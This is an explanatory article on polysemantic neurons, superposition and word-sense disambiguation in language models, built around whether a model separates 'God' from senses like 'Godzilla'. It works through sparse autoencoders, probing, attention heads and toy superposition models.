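# Polysemanticity and concept entanglement in language models: can "God" be kept separate from unrelated senses?

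## What would it mean for a model to keep "God" separate?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out which numbers, alone or in combination, represent which concepts. This is hard because many individual units in the model respond to several unrelated things (polysemanticity), and because changing the representation of one concept often changes another (concept entanglement). Words with several meanings are useful for studying both problems, since people usually agree on which meaning a sentence uses.

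"God" became an example in November 2023, when Scott Alexander wrote about a small model from the AI company Anthropic in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic's researchers had trained a second network to break the small model's activity into simpler parts. One part, number 2663, was active on "God" in many different uses, and its activity made the model more likely to continue with "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla". Alexander asked whether the model should separate God, the creator of the universe, from the "God" in "Godzilla". He guessed that GPT-4, a far larger model, probably does, and that the small model didn't have enough capacity to do so. He also guessed that a finer breakdown would split the part into one for religion and one for monster names, and perhaps later into separate parts for God in Christianity,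 in Judaism and in philosophy.

Unlike the guess about GPT-4, which is about the model itself, the guess about a finer breakdown is about the researcher's tool. A researcher chooses how many parts the second network can use, and that choice doesn't change the model.

### The uses of the word

WordNet, Princeton University's database of English word senses, has four noun senses of "god" (reproduced in HyperDic's *god*): the one creator of the monotheistic religions, any supernatural being with power over some part of the world, a man so superior that he seems like a deity to others, and a material idol. None of them covers the exclamation "Oh God", which Dictionary.com's entry for *god* lists separately as an interjection. An experiment that takes its senses from WordNet's nouns will therefore miss that use.

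| Use | Example | Link to the God of monotheism |
|---|---|---|
| The God of monotheism | Does she believe in God? | |
| A god among many | Ares was the Greek god of war. | Both are supernatural beings |
| Exclamation | God, do we have to listen to this nonsense? | An oath, often with no religious intent |
| Admired person | Hendrix was a guitar god. | Metaphor |
| Godfather | Her godfather came to the christening. | Contains the word "god" |
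| Godfrey | Godfrey missed his train. | Contains an old Germanic form of the word |
| Godzilla | Godzilla flattened half of Tokyo. | Letters only |

The guitar god comes from Merriam-Webster's *god*, which gives Jimi Hendrix as the example. In the last three rows, "godfather" and "Godfrey" are related to "god" by origin, while "Godzilla" only shares its spelling. Dictionary.com traces *godfather* to Old English *godfæder*, from "god" and "father", though the word now also means the head of a Mafia family. DMNES's *Godfrey*, an entry in a dictionary of medieval names, derives the name from Germanic words for "deity" and "peace". According to SF Encyclopedia's *Gojira*, "Godzilla" anglicises a Japanese blend of "gorilla" and *kujira*, "whale".

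Linguists call a word with several senses polysemous, and use the term homonymy when the senses of one form are unrelated, as with a river bank and a savings bank. Few of the senses in the table are unrelated in this way, so a model should not keep them all completely separate. If its representations of the God of Abraham and Zeus had nothing in common, it would miss something true about both. Separating Godzilla from "God" would lose nothing, because the two share no meaning.

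### What a model holds at a word

Models read text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Depending on the model's vocabulary, "Godzilla" may be split into "God" and "zilla", so the words for the creator and the monster can begin with the same token. The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token and updates it through a series of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector.

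Each layer has two parts, which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe as follows. Attention moves information between positions in the text, which is how the vector at "God" can pick up something from an earlier "prayed". A feed-forward block, the MLP, then works on each token's vector alone. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Leaving out a normalising step, the MLP does this:

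new h = h + B·σ(A·h + a) + b

Here h is the vector, A and B are learned tables of weights, a and b are learned offsets, and σ is a function that passes large positive numbers through and pushes negative ones towards zero. The outputs of σ are the neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) studies most closely a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. A concept can have a neuron to itself, or it can be a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many coordinates.

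In most language models, attention covers only the current word and earlier ones, so the vector at a word reflects nothing that comes after it. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, give the example of two sentences that open with "She loves summer", one continuing with a complaint about the heat and the other with praise for the warm evenings. The vectors for the shared opening are the same in both sentences. When the researchers fed texts of this kind twice in a row to Mistral-7B, an open model, the vectors for the opening of the second copy did carry information about the ending, because the ending had already appeared in the first copy.

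For a text that starts with "God", this means the model computes the same vector at that token whether "bless" or "zilla" comes next. A bigger model would have the same limit. The model can distinguish the two only from earlier words, such as a review's mention of Tokyo and radioactive lizards, or one token later, when the vector at "zilla" can draw on the "God" before it. Models such as BERT, which read in both directions, don't have this limit. Ait Hou and Hwa measure at the last token of each word, when the model has read the whole word.

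Researchers often compare two activation vectors by their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1 whatever their lengths, and vectors at right angles score 0. A high score doesn't show that a model has confused two senses. Suppose a model had only two neurons, and "God" gave (3, 4) in a prayer and (4, 3) in an exclamation. The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, which is very high. The two uses are still easy to tell apart, because the second number minus the first is +1 for the prayer and −1 for the exclamation.

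### Polysemous words, polysemantic units

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reserves "polysemous" for words and "polysemantic" for what happens inside a model. "Space" is polysemous, and GPT-2 receives it as the same single token whether it means outer space or a gap between two teeth. A polysemantic neuron may have nothing to do with any such word. In Anthropic's small model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews several explanations for such neurons, including superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

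Whether a neuron is monosemantic, the opposite of polysemantic, depends on what counts as a single concept, as Gurnee and colleagues concede. A neuron that responded to Zeus, Allah and Jehovah would be monosemantic if the concept were "deity", but it would not help distinguish the God of monotheism from the god of war.

### Sparse autoencoders

The second network in Alexander's example was a sparse autoencoder. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the paper he was writing about, trained such networks on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x and tries to rewrite it as a sum of a few directions from a large set. It does so in two steps:

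encoder: f = ReLU(E·(x − b) + c)

decoder: x̂ = D·f + b

E and D are learned tables of weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f gives the strength of one feature on this token, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over very many vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

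The squared distance on the left is the reconstruction error, which is smaller when the copy is more faithful. The sum on the right is the sparsity penalty, which grows with feature activity and so pushes most features to zero on any given token. The researcher sets λ, the weight of the penalty. Minegishi and colleagues add that one has to limit the length of D's columns, since otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking every activity and enlarging D to compensate.

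Researchers train the autoencoder without labels, such as one marking a text as religious. Afterwards, a person has to infer what each feature seems to mean from the texts on which it is active. The researcher also chooses the number of features, called the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096.

The two-neuron example shows how much this choice can matter. With the offsets at zero and a single feature, the autoencoder's best compromise is the direction halfway between prayer and exclamation. This rebuilds both vectors as roughly (3.5, 3.5), with a squared error of 0.5 and an activity of about 4.95. With two features, it can point one at each vector, which reduces the error to zero and raises the activity only to 5. Unless λ is very large, two features therefore give a lower loss. The same two vectors can thus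 produce either a blended "God" feature or a separate feature for each sense, depending on the size of the dictionary.

### Three tests of "separate"

The word "separate" covers at least three different claims:

1. Someone who reads the whole activation vector can tell which sense is in play.
2. A single neuron or feature responds to one sense only.
3. A researcher can change one sense while the others stay put.

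A difference between two whole vectors is not enough to show that a model separates the senses of "God". *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard training, two different texts almost surely give a left-to-right model different vectors at their last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, none of which found two texts with the same vector. So the vector for "God" after "she prayed to" differs from the one after "oh my", but it also differs from the one after "he prayed to", where the sense is the same. A more useful test is whether a simple rule can pick out the sense. Researchers therefore train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled vectors, and test it on new ones. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that probes are typically linear because the aim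 is to measure how easily the information can be extracted.

The choice of sentences matters as much as the choice of probe. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe trained to tell politicians' names from random tokens may only have learned to detect people. Similarly, if all the prayers came from scripture and all the exclamations from chat logs, a probe could score well by detecting the genre rather than the sense of "God".

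A model can pass this test even if its neurons fail the single-unit test. For example, the two neurons might give (3, 4) and (6, 8) for prayers and (4, 3) and (8, 6) for exclamations. The second number minus the first is still a direction that separates the senses, since it is positive for both prayers and negative for both exclamations. Neither neuron separates them on its own. The first gives 3 and 6 for prayers and 4 and 8 for exclamations, so no cut-off divides them, and the second gives the same values with the senses swapped.

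Bricken and colleagues found a case of this with Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens. Arabic made up 81% of the tokens that activated one of their features, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No neuron was as specific to Arabic. When they searched every neuron's top 20 examples, they found only one Arabic example. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. However, Arabic script is a much cruder property than a sense of "God", and the researchers say they picked features that were easy to check.

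Word senses seem to follow the same pattern. Ait Hou and Hwa count a neuron as sense-selective when its average activity on two senses of a word differs by more than two standard deviations, and under 1% of neurons qualify. Yet a linear classifier using all the MLP neurons in GPT-2 identified the right sense 88.3% of the time on a standard set of 20 ambiguous words. Alexander's example, feature 2663, is one feature in one dictionary, so its failure on the single-unit test doesn't show whether a probe on the small model's whole vector could distinguish the model's uses of "God".

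Changing one sense without affecting the others is a stricter test than finding it with a probe, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Huang and colleagues score this kind of change, though for facts about an entity rather than senses of a word. They run a model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the part of the vector that supposedly encodes the continent with the value it takes in a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia, and the Cause score is the share of cases in which it does. They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain French, and the Iso score is the share of answers that stay the same. The final score is the average of the two, so a replacement that does nothing gets 0.5, from a perfect Iso score and a Cause score of zero. Huang and colleagues also point out that a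 perfect final score may be impossible, because a model might not store two attributes separately.

For "God", the equivalent would be to change how a model handles the exclamation without changing how it handles the deity. Features that each respond to one sense don't guarantee this. In the two-feature dictionary above, the directions for prayer and exclamation have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so moving a vector one unit along the first also moves it 0.96 units along the second.

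## How does a model use context to pick a sense?

A model looks up the same starting vector for "God" in a psalm and in "Oh God, my keys". Researchers call this vector the input embedding, or a static vector, since the surrounding text doesn't affect it. Any distinction between the senses has to come from the layers that follow.

### What one vector can hold

Older programs such as word2vec and GloVe also give each word a single static vector, which they learn from the words that tend to occur near it. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what such a vector contains when the word has several senses. For "tie", which can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match, their answer is a weighted sum:

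v_tie ≈ α₁·v_tie1 + α₂·v_tie2 + α₃·v_tie3 + …

Here v_tie1 is the vector the clothing sense would have if someone had labelled every "tie" in the training text by hand with its sense and treated each sense as a separate word. If a word has two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times, their weights are f₁/(f₁ + f₂) and f₂/(f₁ + f₂), so the more frequent sense contributes more to the word's vector. Suppose the religious sense of "God" had the vector (3, 4), the exclamation had (4, 3), and three-quarters of all uses were religious. The static vector would be 0.75·(3, 4) + 0.25·(4, 3) = (3.25, 3.75).

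The sum comes from averaging over a word's contexts. Arora and colleagues assume that a slowly changing topic generates a text, and that a word is more likely to appear the better its vector matches the topic's. Under that assumption, one can compute a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around all its occurrences, then applying a linear transformation shared by every word. If three-quarters of the passages around "God" are religious, they supply three-quarters of the average, and the linear transformation preserves that proportion.

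To test the formula, the researchers merged random pairs of words into artificial words whose two "senses" they knew in advance. With ten pairs, the predicted and trained vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7. The fit was looser for real words, whose sense vectors the researchers built from WordNet's definitions and example sentences. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the type of word vector.

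*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out that the sense vectors need not be perpendicular for the sum to hold. The distance between them seems to depend on how related the senses are. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) measured how widely a word's 20 nearest neighbours were spread in word2vec vectors trained on cooking texts. The average distance was 0.28 for homonyms, 0.24 for words with related senses and 0.21 for words with one sense.

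Getting the senses back out is harder, because countless pairs of vectors add up to (3.25, 3.75). Arora and colleagues narrowed the options by making all words share about 2,000 directions, which they call atoms, and allowing each word at most five:

v_w = α_w1·A₁ + α_w2·A₂ + … + error

They then used sparse coding to search for the atoms and weights that gave the smallest total squared error over the whole vocabulary. The five atoms for "tie" lie near "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "teams"; "scoreline" and "goalless"; "wires" and "cables"; and "operatic" and "soprano". The opera atom is a mistake, as the last atom or two often are. Allowing more than five atoms didn't help, because some of the weights became too small to distinguish from noise. By the same reasoning, a sense that accounts for 1% of a word's uses would have a weight of 0.01, so the "guitar god" sense would leave hardly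 any trace in the vector for "god".

In one test, the method had to find a word's true senses among 20 candidates. About 65% of its choices were correct, and it found about 75% of the true senses. Non-native English speakers did about as well.

*xSense* (Chang, Chi and colleagues, 2018) replaced sparse coding with a sparse autoencoder and used context to choose a word's sense. It kept the five strongest entries for the word and weighted each by how well it matched an average vector for the sentence.

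### The "Apple" test

Arora and colleagues' derivation covers older word vectors, not the inside of a modern language model. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) looked for two senses in one vector inside LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta. They fed the model a bare word such as "France" and used the resulting vector as a direction. They then fed it phrases that imply a class without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", and assigned each phrase to the class whose direction it matched best.

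Two of their sets include "Apple", one made up of four fruits and the other of four companies, with 50 phrases per class. When they combined the sets and used one "Apple" direction for both the fruit and the company, the method sorted 69% of the phrases correctly. With separate directions for "Fruit apple" and "Company Apple", it sorted 65.7% correctly. They conclude that the vector for "Apple" contains both meanings and that context changes the strength of each.

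This is weak evidence. The phrases describe an apple or the company without using the word, so the test can't show context picking a sense of "Apple". With the single label, fruit and company phrases both count as correct, so confusion between them would go unnoticed. The percentages also cover all the classes together. If all 400 phrases count equally, the score could have reached 69% with all 100 Apple phrases wrong and 92% of the others right. That is unlikely, since the researchers' plots show phrases clustering around their class directions, but a separate score for the Apple phrases would have settled it. The 3.3-point gap doesn't mean much either, because it is about the size of the sampling error and the single-label version has one fewer class to choose from.

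Saurez and colleagues also offer a theorem that a word's vector gives the direction of the concept it names, but the proof assumes that the word expresses the concept unambiguously. "Apple" and "God" are both ambiguous, so a direction taken from the bare word "God" could blend several senses.

### From the cue to the word

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studies sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Only the adjective differs, but the first lamb is meat and the second is an animal. The model starts with the same vector at "lamb" in both sentences, so it can separate the two senses only if attention carries information about the adjective to that position.

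An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, each with its own learned tables of weights: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Write h for the vector at "lamb" and g for the vector at any word up to and including "lamb". Leaving out normalising steps and offsets, one head does the following:

query: q = W_Q·h

key: k = W_K·g

score: s = q·k / √d, where d is the number of entries in q

weight: a = exp(s) / (the sum of exp(s) over all the words so far)

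value: v = W_O·W_V·g

new h = h + (the sum of a·v over all the words so far)

The score is large when the query from "lamb" and the key from another word point in similar directions. Training can therefore produce tables that give a high score to a noun and the adjective before it. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose that "marinated" gets a score of 2.5 and the other four words, including "lamb" itself, get 0. Since exp(2.5) is about 12.2 and exp(0) is 1, "marinated" has a weight of 12.2/(12.2 + 4), or about 0.75, and each of the others has about 0.06. Suppose also that the vector at "lamb" has only two numbers, one for food and one for animals, and starts as (1, 1). If the value from "marinated" is (2, 0) and the other values are zero, the head adds 0.75·(2, 0) = (1.5, 0), which makes the vector (2.5, 1). In the other sentence, if "friendly" gets the same score and has the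 value (0, 2), the vector becomes (1, 2.5). The cosine similarity between the two "lamb" vectors falls from 1 to 0.69.

In this example the head has changed the balance between the senses without removing the wrong one. The animal part of the marinated lamb is still 1. A value with negative entries could reduce that part, and so could the MLP that follows. Saurez and colleagues similarly say that a head's queries and keys set how much of a feature moves from one word to another, while the value tables set its direction when it arrives.

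### Heads that learn to find the cue

The sentences come from RAW-C, a set of 672 sentence pairs. People rated how related the two uses of a word were in each pair, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for the same sense. Each word appears in four sentences, two for each sense, which makes two same-sense pairs and four different-sense pairs. Rivière and Trott kept the 504 noun pairs, in which the cue comes before the noun. In the verb pairs, the cue comes after the verb ("broke the promise"), so a left-to-right model hasn't seen it yet when it processes the verb.

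They ran the pairs through Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (learned weights), all trained on the same text. For each pair, they computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two noun vectors. Each model's score is the R² at its best layer, which is the share of the variation in the human ratings that these distances account for.

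| Model or comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.15 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.524 |
| Pythia-6.9B, the best of the models | 0.598 |
| Agreement between human raters | 0.64 |

Each tenfold increase in model size added about 0.16 to R² on average, but the gains shrank as models got larger. The 410M model reached 92% of the 12B model's score with about 3% of its parameters. R² is higher when a model places related senses closer together than unrelated ones, which is what one would want for Zeus and the God of Abraham. It doesn't measure how often a model gets the sense right, and a low score doesn't show that the senses are impossible to tell apart.

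Pythia's developers published copies of the models saved at many points in training, so Rivière and Trott could see when the skill appeared. R² jumped at steps 1,000 and 2,000, after about 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, the 14M model was close to its final score, but the larger models kept improving.

In the 14M model, two heads in layer 3 began giving the cue more weight at about the same time. By the end of training, the stronger head, head 2, gave it an average weight of 0.76. Three stress tests checked what these heads and their counterparts in the 410M model were responding to.

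The simplest explanation for a head's weight on the cue is that the head always gives most of its weight to the previous word. To test this, Rivière and Trott subtracted each head's average weight on the previous word from its weight on the cue. Both heads in the small model gave the cue extra weight during training, but only head 2 still did at the end. Eleven heads in the 410M model also gave the cue extra weight.

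When the cue was further from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 now attended mainly to "of". Head 1 still attended to the adjective, as did several heads in the 410M model.

They also changed the cue's part of speech, using a verb before an ambiguous noun ("He polished the case" against "He filed the case") or a noun before an ambiguous verb ("The promise was broken"). In the 14M model, almost entirely different heads responded to the two kinds of cue, and few of them had responded in the original test. Some heads in the 410M model responded to the cue whatever its part of speech. The small model seems to have a few narrow heuristics that happen to help with ambiguous nouns, while the larger one has something closer to a general method.

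### Removing the heads

High attention to a cue doesn't prove that the head matters, so Rivière and Trott disabled heads and measured R² again. They either set the query and key tables to zero or reset them to their values from the first step of training. In the lamb example, zeroing the tables would make every score 0 and give each of the five words a weight of 0.2. For comparison, they also disabled other heads in the same layers.

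In the 14M model, zeroing the two cue heads lowered R² by about 0.03 more than zeroing the comparison heads did. This is a large loss for a model that scores only 0.15, an extra 21 percentage points relative to the intact model's score. With the first-step values, the extra loss was 33 points. In the 410M model, zeroing the six heads that had done best overall produced an extra loss of about 0.001. This loss occurred mainly in the first twelve layers, and there was none at the best layer, the 24th.

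Redundancy could explain the difference. The 410M model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the 14M model, and several may move the same cue. In the lamb example, a single head supplied the whole 1.5. Levelling its weights to 0.2 would reduce that to 0.4 and raise the cosine similarity between the two lambs from 0.69 to 0.95. If ten heads supplied 0.15 each, levelling one head's weights in the same way would reduce the total only to 1.39 and raise the similarity only to 0.71. Heads in later layers can also compensate, because they can still use the vector at "marinated". That would fit the finding that the loss faded by the final layers.

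Rivière and Trott offer redundancy as a likely explanation but didn't test it directly. One test would be to disable larger and larger groups of heads in the 410M model and see whether R² eventually collapses. They also note that these heads may not be specific to ambiguous words. A head that moves information from "marinated" to "lamb" may do the same for "pork", which needs no disambiguation.

The location of the heads depends partly on chance during training. Rivière and Trott examined nine more copies of the 14M model, trained from different random starting weights. R² rose at about the same training steps in all of them, but the head with the most weight on the cue was in layer 3 in roughly half and in layer 4 in the rest. A researcher who found the head that separates two senses of "God" in one model therefore couldn't expect to find it in the same place in another.

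### Related and unrelated senses in the later layers

Kawin Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that a word's vectors become more specific to their context in higher layers. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found a more complicated pattern in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They compared homonyms such as "bank" with words whose senses are related, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. For both kinds, the word's vectors in the two contexts were furthest apart in the middle layers and then became somewhat more alike. The next-word predictions read off each layer differed most near the final layer, where the vectors had become more alike.

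They also copied the vector at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other, layer by layer. Copying in late layers still moved the predictions towards those for the source sentence, so the remaining difference between the vectors matters even though cosine similarity makes it look small. If this holds for Pythia, Rivière and Trott's distances may understate how well the larger models separate senses.

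Some of the sentence pairs weaken the study. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to and including "bank", so a left-to-right model gives that word the same vector in both, and copying the vector from one sentence to the other can't change anything. Pairs such as "the grizzly bear" and "she couldn't bear" are better evidence because the cue comes before the ambiguous word, although "bear" also changes from a noun to a verb.

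### How often current models get it right

Researchers can also ask a model which sense a word has, without examining its vectors. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave 57 models sentences containing a target word and asked them to choose its sense from a list of WordNet senses. The best model chose correctly 95.6% of the time, and the top three model families were too close to rank. Most of the researchers work at Glite, a company that is building a dictionary for English learners.

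The best specialised systems had scored between about 79% and 83% for years, and GPT-4o scored 83.2% on an earlier version of the same test. Part of the rise comes from Philippov and colleagues correcting 211 answers and removing 56 items that had no good answer. They also describe 95.6% as an upper limit on what models would score without being given a list of senses.

This figure isn't comparable to the 91.25% that a human expert scored in a 2025 study by Meconi and colleagues, because the expert worked on 400 items with the older labels. GPT-4o scored 82.5% in that study. On the hardest items, three lexicographers often disagreed, with agreement of 0.537 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best models scored slightly below the experts on those items when choosing between WordNet's fine senses. With broader senses, the gap was no longer statistically detectable under any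 of the four sense lists tested.

Alexander's guess that a model as large as GPT-4 separates the senses of "God" looks plausible in the light of these scores. They are averages over many English words, though, and words differ. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) reports results word by word for a task in which a model has to say whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. With the possible senses listed in the prompt, the percentages of correct answers in one setup included these:

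| Word | Llama 3, larger | Llama 3, smaller | DeepSeek, larger | DeepSeek, smaller | Mistral, larger | Mistral, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 97.9 | 68.4 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 79.7 | 50.5 |
| bank | 97.8 | 71.7 | 97.8 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 60.9 |
| bass | 89.4 | 75.0 | 88.0 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 63.4 |
| club | 72.9 | 64.6 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 54.2 |

The larger version did better on all four words, but even the best result for "club" was only 76%.

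Models also struggle with rare senses. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites a 2026 overview by Roberto Navigli that reports persistent failures on them. *Inspicio* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from several earlier studies and adds that models also have trouble with senses that depend on subtle cues. Errors are therefore more likely when "god" refers to the guitarist than when it refers to the deity.

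## When does limited capacity force concepts to share space?

Alexander guessed that Anthropic's small model didn't have enough capacity to separate God from the start of "Godzilla". One kind of capacity is the number of dimensions in an activation vector. In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can all be perpendicular to each other, so if a model stores more than d concepts as directions, some of those directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, the false signal that one active concept adds to the reading of another.

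### A network with known concepts

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out when superposition appears. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each concept. A concept's number is zero when the concept is absent and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h, with d entries, and then tries to rebuild x:

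h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b) = ReLU(WᵀW·x + b)

Column i of the table W is the direction for concept i, written W_i. To read concept i back, the network takes the product of h with that same direction, adds an offset from b and replaces a negative result with zero. Training makes this quantity as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

loss = the sum over all concepts of I_i·(x_i − x′_i)²

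I_i is the importance of concept i, which stands for how much the concept would help a real model's predictions. The researchers know what the concepts are because they generate x themselves, whereas they rarely know the concepts in a language model.

The network can drop a concept, give it its own dimension or store it in superposition. In the smallest case, with two concepts and one dimension, the network can keep only the first concept, W = (1, 0), keep only the second, W = (0, 1), or store both in opposite directions, W = (1, −1).

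*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the errors for a simpler version, in which each concept is either 0 or 1 and is independently present with probability p. Dropping one concept gives an average error of p. With opposite directions, h is the first concept minus the second, so a positive h means the first is present and a negative h means the second is. This works unless both are present, in which case they cancel, h is 0, and both are decoded as absent. The error is then 2, and this happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p². Sharing is therefore better when p is below one half. At p = 0.1, it reduces the average error from 0.1 to 0.02.

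The threshold depends on the concepts' relative importance. If the first concept has importance 1 and the second has importance I, dropping the second gives a loss of I·p and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)·p². If the second concept is a tenth as important as the first, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping it only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the second is ten times as important, the threshold is the same, but above it the loss is lowest when the network drops the first concept and gives the second the whole dimension.

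Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a similar range, with importances from 0.1 to 10 and concepts present in anything from 1% to 100% of inputs. They found all three outcomes, with abrupt switches between them. Their networks with five concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions followed the same pattern:

| How often a concept is absent | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Almost never | Gives the two most important concepts a dimension each and drops the other three |
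| 80% of the time | Stores four concepts as two opposite pairs and drops the least important |
| 90% of the time | Stores all five as a pentagon |

Concepts don't share space without the ReLU. A purely linear network can't remove the interference that sharing causes, so it keeps only the d most important concepts, however rare they are.

### Five concepts in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the five concepts, in order around it, are the deity, tennis, tax, monsters and cheese, each with a direction of length 1. Neighbours are 72° apart, so their directions have a product of cos 72° = 0.309. The other pairs are 144° apart, with a product of −0.809. With no offset, the readings are as follows:

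| What is present | Deity | Tennis | Tax | Monsters | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deity, before the ReLU | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Deity, after the ReLU | 1 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0.309 |
| Deity and tax, after the ReLU | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0 | 0 |

When only the deity is present, the ReLU removes the two large negative readings but leaves two small false ones. When the deity and tax are both present, the network's strongest reading is for tennis, which is absent.

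An offset can remove the small false readings. If each direction has a length of about 1.2 and each offset is −0.447, a deity of strength 1 gives a reading of 1 and its neighbours give 0. The trained pentagons do have slightly longer directions and negative offsets. But this also makes the readings for weaker inputs too low, so a deity of strength 0.5 gives a reading of only 0.28.

The pentagon also produces polysemantic units. If the deity's direction lies along the first coordinate of h, that coordinate is 1 for the deity and 0.309 for both tennis and cheese. The second coordinate is positive for both tennis and tax.

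To measure how much room each concept gets, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define its capacity:

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The sum covers every concept, including i. In the pentagon, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 2·0.309² + 2·0.809² = 2.5, so each concept has 0.4 of a dimension and all five together have 2. The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. A concept with its own dimension has a capacity of 1, one in an opposite pair has 0.5, and a dropped concept has 0.

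The formula squares the overlaps, so it counts −0.809 as heavy interference even though the ReLU removes it when only one concept is present. The formula therefore measures how crowded the directions are, not how many errors the crowding causes.

Scherlis and colleagues also worked out the best way to divide the space, using a different small network that has to compute a weighted sum of its squared inputs. A concept should receive more capacity until the next bit would reduce the loss by less than it would elsewhere. Write v for a concept's importance, λ for a threshold that depends on the competition for space, and κ for the kurtosis of the inputs, which is high when they are usually zero and occasionally large. When κ is above 3, the rule is:

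- if v is above λ, the concept gets a full dimension;
- if v is between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, it gets part of one;
- if v is below 2λ/(κ − 1), the network drops it.

κ is 100 for an input that is zero 99% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be a fixed positive or negative value. Concepts with an importance between about λ/50 and λ then share dimensions, and a concept with importance λ/2 gets about 0.49 of a dimension. If the input is non-zero at least a third of the time, κ is 3 or less and no concepts share dimensions, so the network gives the most important concepts a full dimension each and drops the rest.

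A network can drop some concepts even when all of them are equally important. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the network's width and the statistics of the data determine whether it represents every concept or drops some. A rare sense such as "guitar god" would be a likely candidate for dropping, because it contributes little to a language model's total loss. That would fit the trouble models have with rare senses, but the paper's experiments didn't include words.

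### Hundreds or thousands of dimensions

In a language model's much wider vectors, overlaps can be far smaller. The squared coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so in d dimensions each is 1/d on average. The squared overlap between two random directions is therefore 1/d on average, which makes a typical overlap about 1/√d. If k other concepts are active with strength 1, their contributions to a reading have random signs and partly cancel. The squares of these contributions add up to about k/d, so the typical noise in the reading is about √(k/d).

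With 100 other active concepts and a true signal of 1, the noise is about 0.44 in 512 dimensions, the number of neurons in Anthropic's small model, and about 0.16 in 4,096. If the noise follows a bell curve and the model treats any reading above 0.5 as "present", it would wrongly detect about 1,300 of every 10,000 absent concepts in 512 dimensions, but only about 7 in 4,096. The choice of 100 active concepts is only for illustration, and training can do better than the random directions assumed here.

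The noise formula doesn't include the total number of concepts. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg et al., 2026) shows that this exponential growth is possible even if the next layer has to read every concept with a fixed linear map. The number of concepts active at once is a tighter limit.

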